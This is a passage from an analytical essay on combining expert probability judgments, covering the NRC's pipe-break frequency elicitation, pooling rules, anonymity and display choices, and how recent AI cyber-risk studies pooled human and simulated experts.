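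The assumption of no bias is hard to check. To support it, the analysts cited the practice questions, on which the group's answers were closer to the truth than individuals' answers. But errors about how many older men have diabetes may cancel out even if errors about unprecedented pipe breaks do not. Many panellists also started from the same base cases, so a mistake in one could have pushed all their estimates in the same direction.

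Operating records provided a better test, but only for small breaks. Boiling-water reactors had recorded about 5.5 small breaks per 10,000 years of operation. The NRC's main estimate was 6.5, and the linear pool's was 14. (The main estimate is the baseline after the analysts widened the ranges of the most confident panellists, which raised the 7-inch mean only from 6.2 to 7.3 per million years.) This counts in favour of the geometric mean, but the two methods differ here by little more than a factor of two, and a method that works for half-inch breaks may still fail for 7-inch ones.

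The NRC also sets out the case for the linear pool. If the panel is a random sample of the experts in the field, the average of their distributions is an unbiased estimate of the average across the whole field. The average also keeps the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among experts. However, the analysts had selected the panel for its variety. Nobody knew whether a tenth of the profession shared Panellist C's view or hardly anyone did, and equal weights can't take account of that.

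The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed a draft in December 2004 and advised the NRC to revise it before asking for public comment. The draft's summary gave only the baseline figures and took no position on whether anyone should use them. The committee objected that this put an "extraordinary burden" on users, most of whom know little about pooling expert opinion. It wanted the analysts to act as the integrator described in the 1997 earthquake report and give the distribution they judged best represented what the expert community knew. George Apostolakis, one of that report's seven authors, was on the committee.

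The committee also pointed out that averaging percentiles departed from earlier practice. The NRC's large 1990 study of severe reactor accidents and the EPRI earthquake study had averaged the experts' probability distributions. Plant risk models require a whole distribution as input, and separate confidence intervals around a median and a 95th percentile don't provide one. The analysts showed the committee some linear-pool results at its December meeting, and the final report included them in full.

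In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, Brothers (2005), an outside reviewer, considered the geometric mean the most reasonable choice for very small frequencies with a few high outliers, but accepted that no rule suits every case. Brothers noted that people worry about one or two members dominating a group discussion, and argued that a formula that lets one or two outliers dominate is just as bad. Overly cautious estimates can also divert money from more useful safety work.

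This comparison is only partly convincing. A forceful speaker can dominate a meeting without any evidence, whereas Panellist C dominated the linear pool's mean because of a stated view about cracks. The right response depends on whether that view is correct, which further analysis of the pipes might establish but neither formula can.

The staff answered the committee at a public workshop in November 2005. *Public Workshop on "Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process"* (Greene, 2005) records that aggregation had attracted more comments than anything else in the draft. The staff said they had chosen the geometric mean to keep one extremely high or low answer from dominating. They also thought it inappropriate to recommend a set of figures without knowing the details of the application.

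That reply is fair for applications in general, since someone deciding which pipes to inspect first may want a typical figure, while someone calculating expected losses needs a mean. It is weaker for the transition break size. The commissioners had asked for the study with that use in mind and had suggested a criterion based on the mean, so the staff knew enough to say which mean they thought it required.

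The 2008 report still does not recommend a single set of figures, but its summary lists the alternatives. The NRC also put every panellist's numerical answers in its public document library, so users who disagree with the geometric mean can combine the answers using another rule.

### What became of the rule and the figures

The NRC never adopted the rule. Its staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2010 but withdrew it in 2012, while the agency was dealing with the lessons of the Fukushima accident. The NRC ended the rulemaking in 2016. But the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, used the frequencies to estimate the risk that debris from a broken pipe would clog the strainers that protect its emergency pumps.

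The transition break size has since returned in a proposal to allow more highly enriched fuel. For that proposal, the NRC commissioned a new analysis, which Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) report in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*. They used two methods, both based on what was known in 2024. In the first, they simulated crack growth in four of the original base-case pipes, including two sizes of the recirculation pipe that had worried Panellist C. The resulting frequencies were within or below the range of the original base-case estimates.

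In the second method, they updated the rate of cracks and leaks with operating records from 2005 to mid-2024, then multiplied it by the chance that such a defect leads to a break. For breaks of 7 inches or more, the new frequencies were at least ten times lower than those in the 2008 report.

This is evidence, but not proof, that the geometric mean was right and Panellist C was wrong. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the fall to improvements such as better water chemistry, more inspections and more resistant materials, so the plants have changed since the panel answered. The second method also depends partly on the panel. There were too few large breaks to measure how often a crack leads to one, so the analysts derived that chance from the geometric mean of the original panellists' estimates. A linear pool would probably have given a similar median but a much longer upper tail.

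The absence of large breaks since 2004 doesn't settle the question either. Roughly 30 US boiling-water reactors running for 20 years provide about 600 reactor-years of experience. If 7-inch breaks happened as often as the linear pool's mean implies, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 86%. At the baseline mean, it would be 99.6%.

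## Why publish each expert's judgment beside the aggregate?

If ten experts each put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, the linear pool is 1%. It is also 1% if one expert says 10% and the other nine say zero, so a reader who sees only the pool can't tell whether everyone is slightly worried or one person is very worried. The logarithmic pool is 1% for the first panel and zero for the second, but it can also be the same for panels that disagree in other ways. If five experts say 0.1% and five say 9.25%, the logarithmic pool is again 1%.

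The difference between the panels matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Everyone on the first panel moves from 1% to 9.2%, and so does their linear pool. On the second panel, the worried expert moves from 10% to 53% and the other nine stay at zero, so the pool rises only to 5.3%. A reader who had only the published 1% would calculate 9.2% in both cases. An analyst who could see the second panel's individual estimates would also know to ask the worried expert what the others have missed.

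Readers can use the individual judgments to compute either pool, change the weights or leave an expert out, but they can't recover those judgments from a pool. The published judgments have to be fairly complete, though. With only percentiles, readers have to guess the shape of each tail, and they can't calculate performance weights without the experts' answers to the test questions. Each expert also needs the same label on every question so that readers can multiply that expert's own estimates before pooling, as in the earlier example of a three-step attack.

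### When combining is a warning sign

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, goes further and argues that analysts often shouldn't combine experts' judgments at all. Keith first objects that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. An equally weighted linear pool equates the two, so a view held by one expert in ten gets a one in ten chance of being right. On the panel with one worried expert, inviting three colleagues who also say 10% would raise the linear pool from 1% to 3.1% without any new evidence.

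Combining experts' judgments is difficult only when the conclusion depends on which plausible method is used. The 7-inch pipe break was a difficult case because only the baseline mean met the NRC's criterion. Keith thinks analysts should treat such difficulty as a "warning flag" and change the analysis instead of looking for a better formula.

Finally, Keith argues that climate studies too often prepare a cost-benefit calculation for "a benevolent world dictator", who would need a single distribution for everything. Real audiences have narrower questions. An agency that funds research, for example, needs to know where the experts differ and why, while a city planning a sea wall needs to know how high the water might rise there.

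Analysts can find the best decision under each expert's estimate separately. The earlier panel of four put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected losses are $1 billion, $100 million, $10 million and $1 million a year. A measure that reliably prevents it is worth buying at $500,000 a year whichever expert is right, and never worth buying at $2 billion a year, so neither decision requires pooling the estimates. The disagreement matters only for measures that cost between $1 million and $1 billion a year. That range is wide, and within it somebody still has to decide how much to trust each expert.

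### Overlapping experts and rival schools

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run several expert studies of climate change, is also reluctant to combine experts' judgments and prefers to show their range. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, which draws on the 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan warns that if experts have very different models of how the world works, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment.

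In *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues (2009) consider it reasonable to combine experts' distributions that overlap substantially, and find that the choice of method and weights then makes little difference. If some distributions barely overlap, for example because the field has rival schools of thought, they advise running the analysis separately for each school. They stress that choosing experts isn't like drawing a random sample for a poll, since one outlier may be right and everyone else wrong.

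The advice about overlap is less safe for rare disasters, because distributions that overlap in the middle can still differ greatly in the tail. Suppose two experts agree that the median frequency of an accident is 1 per 10,000 years, but one has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log₁₀ scale and the other has 1. The first expert's range lies well inside the second's, but the linear pool's mean is 7.7 accidents per 10,000 years and the logarithmic pool's is 1.4. An analyst should therefore compare the results of several methods before concluding that the choice of method doesn't matter.

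Analyzing each expert's estimates separately also has a limit, because it doesn't correct the bias of experts who are consistently too optimistic or pessimistic. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, recommends separate analysis when experts differ greatly, but notes that some of the differences may come from such bias.

Morgan's firmest rule is never to combine experts' distributions before using them in a non-linear model. Whether combining them does harm depends on the method. Suppose one expert is sure that a quantity is 1, another is sure that it is 3, and the model squares it. Running the model separately for each expert gives 1 and 9, which average 5. Quantile averaging combines the two judgments into 2, and squaring that gives 4. The linear pool keeps 1 and 3 as equally likely values, so the model's results still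 average 5.

But even the linear pool can fail when a model has several uncertain inputs, as in the three-step attack, because pooling each input separately mixes different experts' answers. Running the model once for each expert and pooling the results avoids this, but it needs each expert's judgments, which is another reason to keep them.

### Climate experts side by side

Morgan and Keith followed their own advice in 1995, when they published the results of interviews with 16 US climate scientists. *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2003) reproduces their chart of climate sensitivity, the rise in average temperature that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Each expert has a row, where a line runs from the lowest to the highest value the expert considered possible, with ticks at the 5th and 95th percentiles and a box around the middle half of the distribution.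 Dots mark the median and the mean, and two columns beside the chart list each expert's mean and standard deviation.

All but one of the experts largely agreed about climate sensitivity. They agreed much less about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, a closely related quantity, and some disagreed about whether it would grow or shrink. A linear pool would have put some probability on each direction, but it could have looked the same if every expert had been unsure of the direction. Morgan and colleagues note that scientists had widely discussed climate sensitivity, so part of the agreement may have come from familiarity with the same published range.

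An agreed range can omit values that many experts consider plausible. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave two 90% ranges for the effects of aerosols, tiny airborne particles that mostly cool the planet. Morgan and two colleagues, who had recently interviewed 24 leading aerosol experts, added the two ranges together in a way that overstated the total uncertainty. Even so, 13 of the 24 experts gave a 5th percentile below the combined range, and seven gave a 95th percentile above it. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the IPCC may have been overconfident, although a group that has shared its evidence can reasonably be more confident than its members were separately. Either way, a reader who had only the IPCC's range would not have known that more than half of these experts took larger effects seriously.

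### The case for a single distribution

Many uses need one distribution. A plant's risk model can't run on twelve conflicting inputs, which is partly why the reactor safeguards committee asked the NRC's analysts for a single answer. If analysts decline to supply an aggregate, readers have to make their own. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) describes how, when climate researchers publish emission scenarios without probabilities, some users pick a few scenarios and some assume that all of them are equally likely. A reader who assumes that every expert on a list is equally likely to be right has chosen an equally weighted linear pool, perhaps without realising it.

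Publishing each expert's judgment beside the aggregate gives readers one main result and lets them see whether any expert's view would change it. *A Bayesian framework for health economic evaluation in studies with missing data* shows how this can work in a medical trial where some patients' outcomes are missing. The analyst can run the calculation with each expert's distribution and then with a linear pool of them all.

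Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, make a more political argument for an aggregate. Any expert's view will help some interests and hurt others, so an official who relies on one expert invites accusations of bias. Cooke and Goossens want everyone with a stake in the decision to agree beforehand on how the analysts will choose the experts and combine their judgments. Anyone who rejects the result must then explain what was wrong with a method they had accepted.

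Publishing individual estimates could weaken that agreement, because a company can quote the lowest one and a campaign group the highest. Publishing the aggregate as well won't stop them, but it lets readers see how far the quoted estimate is from the rest. If the estimates are kept secret, an analyst who has seen them can bias the result by picking whichever pool gives a convenient figure, and nobody outside the project can check. Announcing the pooling rule first, then publishing its result with the individual estimates, is better protection. The announcement should also cover awkward cases, such as an estimate of zero under the logarithmic pool.

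A harder problem is that experts' estimates may differ because they answered different questions. Suppose a questionnaire asks for the chance of a catastrophe and doesn't state a period. One expert gives 0.1% for the next year. Another has the same view of the yearly risk but answers for the next century, and gives 9.5%. The published estimates differ almost hundredfold even though the experts agree about the risk.

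*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, reports that the experts thought misunderstood questions might have affected their answers. They also wanted an "I don't know" option, which they considered very different from "very low confidence". Morgan and colleagues, reviewing past elicitations, judge that uncertainty about what a question means can matter as much as, or more than, the technique used to elicit the distribution. They think pilot tests and careful interviews can remove most of this uncertainty.

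If one expert estimates a 0.1% risk over a year and another estimates 9.5% over a century, their linear pool is 4.8%, which is wrong for either period. If the analyst publishes both answers with the experts' reasons, a careful reader may notice the mistake. Without the reasons, the individual figures could mislead readers as badly as the pool.

Two experts can give different answers and both be right if they have different cases in mind. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of medical studies, notes that researchers in other fields usually blame variation between experts on bias and try to reduce it. In most of the studies it covers, the researchers expect wide variation because patients differ. Two doctors can each be right about their own hospital, so the reader needs to know which kind of hospital each answer came from.

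### Names and answers

Analysts can publish every judgment without revealing who gave it. Cooke and Goossens make scrutability one of their basic principles, meaning that competent reviewers can examine all the data and reproduce the results. Under their approach, the public gets the list of experts and their affiliations, the individual assessments labelled "expert 1", "expert 2" and so on, and the experts' written reasons, but only the reviewers can see which name belongs to which assessment. Morgan and colleagues report that most elicitations similarly promise to publish names without linking them to answers.

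One reason to withhold experts' names is that their employers may object to their answers. Cooke and Goossens imagine a toxicologist at a drug company who learns that the report will attach names to answers and replies, "if you want the company viewpoint, ask the president of the company." They also want to protect experts from harassment and lawsuits. Morgan and colleagues worry mainly about peer pressure, especially on questions about extreme values. An expert who says 10% when nine colleagues say zero has the most to lose from being named, and that expert's honest answer also changes the pooled estimate most.

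Experts who can't be identified may take less care, or may slant their answers to suit an employer. Morgan and colleagues are not very worried about this, because experts know that peers may still ask them to defend their responses. But Morgan and colleagues do accept that earlier public positions, funding and political beliefs can influence anyone.

Complete anonymity, in which even the analysts never speak to the experts, has another drawback. According to *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a review of research on foodborne disease, it makes the experts more independent but prevents anyone from checking that they understood the questions. It seems better to let the analysts, but not the public, know who said what.

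Small panels make that promise hard to keep. According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, practitioners recommend at least six experts and see less benefit from adding more than twelve. With so few experts, a distinctive opinion may be enough to identify someone. People who followed the climate debate could probably guess who disagreed with everyone else about climate sensitivity. Written reasons increase the risk. The pipe-break panel included someone from the Swedish regulator, so an answer that relied on Swedish inspection records would have pointed to that person. If each expert keeps the same label across questions, as calculations that use several questions require, anyone who recognizes an expert from one answer can find all of that expert's other answers.

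Anonymity also makes conflicts of interest harder to detect. Readers need to know if experts who work for an industry give lower estimates than the others, but they can't tell when answers are identified only by number. Morgan and colleagues cite a 1994 survey by the economist William Nordhaus on the damage from climate change, which revealed a systematic divide between social and natural scientists. Nobody could have found that divide without knowing the experts' fields.

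One remedy is to publish separate pools for each group, or a pool that leaves out anyone with a financial interest. This works for a large panel but can reveal an individual's estimate on a small one. Suppose an equally weighted linear pool of nine experts is 2%, and the pool without the only industry employee is 1.5%. The employee's estimate must be (9 × 2%) − (8 × 1.5%), or 6%. Confidential review is safer for a panel this small. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so it matters whether the organisation that paid for the study also chose them.

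### Ways to show a divided panel

The table compares four ways to present individual judgments.

| Display | What readers can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One interval per expert | Outliers and differences in confidence | The tail beyond the last percentile |
| Overlaid curves | Whole distributions and where they overlap | Who said what, on a large panel |
| Table with reasons | Why experts disagree, and misread questions | The overall pattern |
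| Probability box | The highest and lowest probability on the panel | How many experts are near each edge |

Intervals suit most panels, but they need a separate mark for the mean, which can fall far outside the interval. For Expert B in the first section, the middle half of the distribution runs from about $150 million to $6.6 billion, but the mean is $50 billion. For rare yes/no events, each expert gives only a single probability, and a log scale is the natural choice. A log scale can't show zero, so the chart must show zeros separately.

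Overlaid density curves can exaggerate the importance of confident experts. If one curve's standard deviation is a quarter of another's, it is four times as tall, although the area under both is the same. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the quantity is below each value, avoid this because they all rise from 0% to 100%.

A probability box, or p-box, consists of the lowest and highest of these cumulative probabilities at each value. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) lists it among several representations of uncertainty that are easier to handle than more general ones. For the equally confident Experts C and D, the p-box gives a chance of between 0.003% and 50% that the accident frequency is above 1 in 1,000. The IPCC used p-boxes for sea-level rise in its 2021 report because different methods of projecting ice-sheet loss gave different distributions.

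A box requires no weights, but it discards information, as a pool does. The box runs from 0% to 10% whether one expert gives 10% and nine give zero, or nine give 10% and one gives zero. With equal weights, the linear pools for these two cases are 1% and 9%. The box also contains many distributions that no expert gave. It is therefore a useful addition to the individual judgments but a poor substitute for them.

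### How people read several forecasts

In *An experimental study of the effect of uncertainty representation on decision making*, participants made hypothetical choices using different summaries of uncertainty. Quantiles and short scenarios helped, but full probability distributions seemed to overload participants and led to relatively poor choices. This favours showing intervals rather than full distributions, at least in a main chart.

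*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) compared individual cumulative curves with probability boxes in three experiments. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best with either display. When most of the curves were close together near one edge, people sometimes discounted the one that stood apart. This is a serious drawback for catastrophe estimates, because on the panel with one expert at 10% and nine at zero, readers might ignore the only expert who raises the linear pool above zero. Printing the pool beside the chart would at least show them how much that expert affects it.

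Some evidence also supports the fear that readers will choose a favourite expert. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* reports two experiments with 500 people each, covering five kinds of chart. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others picked one forecast as the most likely and ignored the rest. Some relied on accidental features of the chart, such as where two curves crossed or the caps at the ends of an interval.

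Zou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Striking a Balance*, tested five levels of aggregation, from showing every forecast to showing a single statistical summary, on 695 people in one experiment and 389 in another. No level was best on all 14 measures, so they recommend choosing one to suit the purpose. Readers may also want different amounts of detail at different times. In *Effects of Forecast Number, Order, and Cost in Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (2024), participants predicting wind speeds could choose how many forecasts to view, and they viewed more when the outcome was more ambiguous. A report could therefore put the aggregate and a simple chart of the experts' judgments first, with the full distributions and reasons in an appendix.

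The experts' reasons should include numbers as well as words. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* describes experiments in which people combined verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. Many seemed to count the verbal forecasts, and became more confident than any of the advisers who made them. A reader who sees ten experts call a catastrophe "unlikely" may conclude that it is very unlikely, even if each expert meant 10%.

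## How have AI risk studies combined their experts?

The AI risk studies that explain their method mostly use an equally weighted linear pool, though they seldom call it that. They differ more in what they average. Some average experts' answers to a single question, and others average each expert's calculation for a whole scenario. They also differ in how much of the experts' disagreement they show.

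### Five answers about malware

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help criminals who have already got into a large company's systems and need working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without a model at 25%. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that researchers rank by how long the fastest human team took. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success.

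The workshop lasted two hours. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and give a first answer, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. They worked in two groups, which separated colleagues from the same organisation. Seven experts answered for all five tasks, but Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misread the question.

The appendix lists anonymous estimates, many with written reasons, so anyone can pool them again. The table uses the final estimates, which come from seven people in the first two rows and five in the other three.

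| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A mean | Group B mean | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
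| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% |

The two pools differ by less than a percentage point because none of these probabilities is close to 0% or 100%. But both hide the split between the groups. On the hardest task, the three people in group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both said 38%. The pooled estimate is about 58%, which isn't close to anyone's answer. The median is 70%, so for this panel, choosing between the mean and the median matters far more than choosing between the two pools.

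Murray and colleagues summarise the experts' view of a model that can solve nearly everything in Cybench as a 40–65% chance of success, but none of the five final answers for the hardest task falls in that range. They do plot the two groups separately and explain the disagreement. Group A thought that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than the exercises, which are tidy, isolated puzzles, and that using a language model well is itself a rare skill.

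The two groups disagree about what a benchmark measures, and Morgan advises running the analysis separately for each school in such cases. Group A expects the model to add 47 percentage points to the 25% baseline, and group B expects it to add 13. A regulator who cares about this step needs to know which group is right, and the combined estimate of 58% is wrong if either of them is.

The pooled figure also depends on which experts happened to stay to the end. Group A supplied three of the five answers, so it has 60% of the weight. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the linear pool to 54.8%. That might be fairer, since people in the same group had influenced each other, which makes the five answers closer to two opinions than five. On the fourth task, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after a discussion with two colleagues who were at 60% by the end. A member of group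 B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to how closely it resembled a real network.

The exclusions are harder to check. The appendix has only five people's answers for each of the three hardest tasks, so it omits the two excluded experts' answers. Including them would have lowered the linear pool for the hardest task to 52.4% if both had said 38%, or raised it to 63% if both had said 75%. Removing people who misunderstood the question is reasonable, but printing their answers with a label would have let readers see the effect.

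### Pooling each step or the whole scenario

Malware is only one step in an attack. As in the earlier three-step example, the estimate for the whole attack depends on whether the analyst pools the experts before or after multiplying the steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each a 90% chance of success while the other gives each 10%. Multiplying first gives 81% for one expert and 1% for the other, and the linear pool of those is 41%. Pooling first gives 50% for each step, and multiplying those gives 25%.

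Pooling each step separately mixes different experts' answers, but this doesn't always lower the result. The effect depends on whether the expert who is more worried about one step is also more worried about the next.

| Experts' chances for the two steps | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90%; 10% and 10% | 25% | 41% |
| 90% and 10%; 10% and 90% | 25% | 9% |

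The logarithmic pool has the same problem. In the first row, it gives 25% when the analyst pools each step and 17% when the analyst pools the two final probabilities. The choice between pooling steps and pooling final probabilities can therefore matter as much as the choice of pooling rule, so an AI risk report that gives only the rule is incomplete.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues pool the final results. They build each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the ones that feed into it. A computer then draws thousands of random samples, each time picking one expert with equal chances and drawing every factor from that expert's distributions. The result is an equally weighted linear pool of whole risk models. They chose this method so that when an expert is worried about several factors at once, each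 sample drawn from that expert reflects all of those worries together.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack. The total risk for each is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. Because four factors are multiplied, it matters a great deal whether the experts' estimates are pooled factor by factor or as totals. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the analysts' best estimates without AI come to about $102 million a year. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double all four factors and another thinks it will change none. The first expects $1.6 billion a year and the second $102 million, so averaging their totals gives $867 million. Averaging their estimates for each factor raises each factor by half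 and gives a total of $516 million.

Drawing from one expert at a time solves the problem between experts but not within each expert. For example, an expert might think AI agents are equally likely to be generally good or generally bad at hacking, and give each of two steps a 90% chance of success if they are good and 10% if they are bad. A computer that draws the two steps independently will sometimes treat agents as good at one and bad at the other. It will put the average chance of both steps succeeding at 25%, when the expert's real view is 41%.

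*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Asking experts about every possible correlation would take many questions, since a model with five parameters has ten pairs and one with ten parameters has 45. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own model doesn't connect the chance that an attack succeeds with the number of criminals who try, although more will presumably try if success becomes more likely.

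### What the ransomware panel shows

Human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario. The analysts approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which required 50 sets of answers. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Skilled forecasters led a discussion of the first answers, and the experts then revised them alone.

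The nine experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about the quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Probabilities can't go above 100%, which probably explains part of the difference.

Some of the experts were also confident despite disagreeing with the rest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* compares the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group's mean. The two should rise together if experts who disagree with their colleagues allow for being wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. A logarithmic pool would have given the confident outliers extra influence, while the linear pool gives every expert a ninth of the weight. If the analysts kept the answer, that equal weight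 also went to an expert whose estimate for one factor was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

The pooled total is so skewed that its mean lies above its 75th percentile. Two of the nine experts supply 22% of the draws, so two people could account for nearly everything above the mean. Alternatively, all nine experts' estimates could have long upper tails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* charts the human panel's combined results and summarizes the arguments on each side, but doesn't list each expert's numbers, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. This is a pity, because the analysts hope that publishing specific numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree. The earlier malware study was smaller and rougher, but its estimates are easier to challenge.

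The distributions are also easy to misread. Experts gave ranges for the average harm in a year, so the pooled distribution describes uncertainty about that average. Its 95th percentile is a pessimistic estimate of the average, not the harm in a very bad year. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably understates the total risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of it, and they would model those losses separately.

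An equally weighted pool of nine experts also limits the claims an analyst can make. As an example of a useful result, Murray and colleagues suggest being "90% confident" that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model reaches a certain score. One expert who is sure that the damage will stay lower keeps the pool's confidence at or below 89%, which rules out a claim of 90% confidence but not one of 85%. A regulator who sets the required confidence level therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how many such dissenters it takes to block a finding.

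### Simulated experts

The human panel took weeks of work for one scenario, so the analysts used language models for the other eight. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different descriptions of a cybersecurity expert and asked it for estimates as each one. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which both panels answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% off. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. Multiplying the factors widens these gaps, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some places more than ten times the simulated panel's. Someone who compared only the probabilities would have concluded that the simulation worked well.

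The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. This could be real agreement, but it seems wrong to treat the panel as five separate opinions, because all five experts come from the same model and the analysts wrote their differences into the prompts. For example, the description of the network defender calls for "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another description makes its expert risk-averse. A second round of answers changed little, as one might expect if no expert knew anything the others didn't.

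Murray and colleagues report that in an earlier test, the simulated experts' estimates and reasons closely matched those of one of two human groups. The ransomware results were again closer to those of the humans who expected less help from AI. If simulated experts tend to agree with one school of thought, adding them to a panel changes its balance. For example, if an analyst had added five simulated experts to the malware workshop and all five had given group B's estimate of 38%, the linear pool for the hardest task would have fallen from 58% to 48% without any new evidence about malware.

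The simulated panels' estimates also imply that the AI of late 2025 reduces the total risk in two of the nine scenarios, attacks on large companies and spying by a leading state. One reason the simulated experts gave, that unreliable tools can slow down a skilled attacker, is plausible. But part of the apparent reduction is a statistical effect of how they expressed uncertainty. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the ransomware baseline, for instance, the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the range runs from 1 to 40, so the mean is well above 10. An expert who answered "10, between 5 and 15" would lower the mean without changing the best guess.

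The published figures for these panels are more complete. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists the simulated panel's pooled values for every factor in the ransomware scenario. With late-2025 AI, the total has a 5th percentile of $8.8 million a year, a most likely value of $103 million and a 95th percentile of $1.7 billion. The list omits the means, which the main charts compare, and doesn't give the five simulated experts' values separately.

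It is also somewhat unclear how the study pooled its estimates. The methodology paper describes taking a simple average of the five simulated experts' estimates, but also drawing from one expert at a time. Averaging the estimates for each factor would discard the disagreement that the second method is meant to keep. The published ransomware values come from 100,000 random samples, which fits the second method better.

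The baseline also depends on judgment. The analysts set it from crime reports and industry surveys, then one outside expert reviewed each scenario, and the analysts usually made any changes the expert requested. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but the review is still one person's opinion, and the expected increase from AI is multiplied by the baseline that person approved.

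### One distribution for each variable

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also propose Bayesian networks, but their aim is to combine test results, incident data and expert opinion in a model that shows how close the world is to a risk that society should not tolerate. They suggest weighting each expert's estimate by that expert's own confidence, and treating the weight as a number of imaginary observations.

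For example, suppose an expert thinks 10% of AI-written phishing campaigns succeed, and the analyst counts this opinion as 20 observations, two of them successes. Researchers then watch 20 real campaigns, of which 10 succeed. The updated estimate is 12 successes in 40, or 30%. If the expert had been very confident and the analyst had counted the opinion as 200 observations, the estimate would be 30 in 220, or about 14%. The same data change the estimate much less when the expert is confident, which is right only if the confidence is justified. The ransomware panel and Cooke's results on how often specialists' ranges miss the truth give little reason to assume that it is.

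In a network, the analyst must again choose the level at which to combine the experts' opinions. If the analyst merges them separately for each variable, the network will mix one expert's view of phishing emails with another's view of company defences, as in the 25% answer above. One remedy is to add a variable that represents which expert is right and connect it to all the others. This is equivalent to drawing every factor from one expert at a time, and it also lets new evidence change the experts' weights as well as the estimates.

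The 22 specialists at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compared this proposal with the scenario method and did not choose between them. Their report lists how to select and combine experimental data, historical data and expert judgment as an open problem. It also warns that if two teams model the same risk with different structures, comparing their results is a separate problem. Two AI risk reports could therefore use the same experts and pooling rule and still not be comparable.

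### Surveys and tournaments

Large surveys depend less on any one person, but their headline figures still depend on how the answers are summarized. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. For questions about dates, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, which is a linear pool. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the change of wording probably matters more than any choice of pool would.

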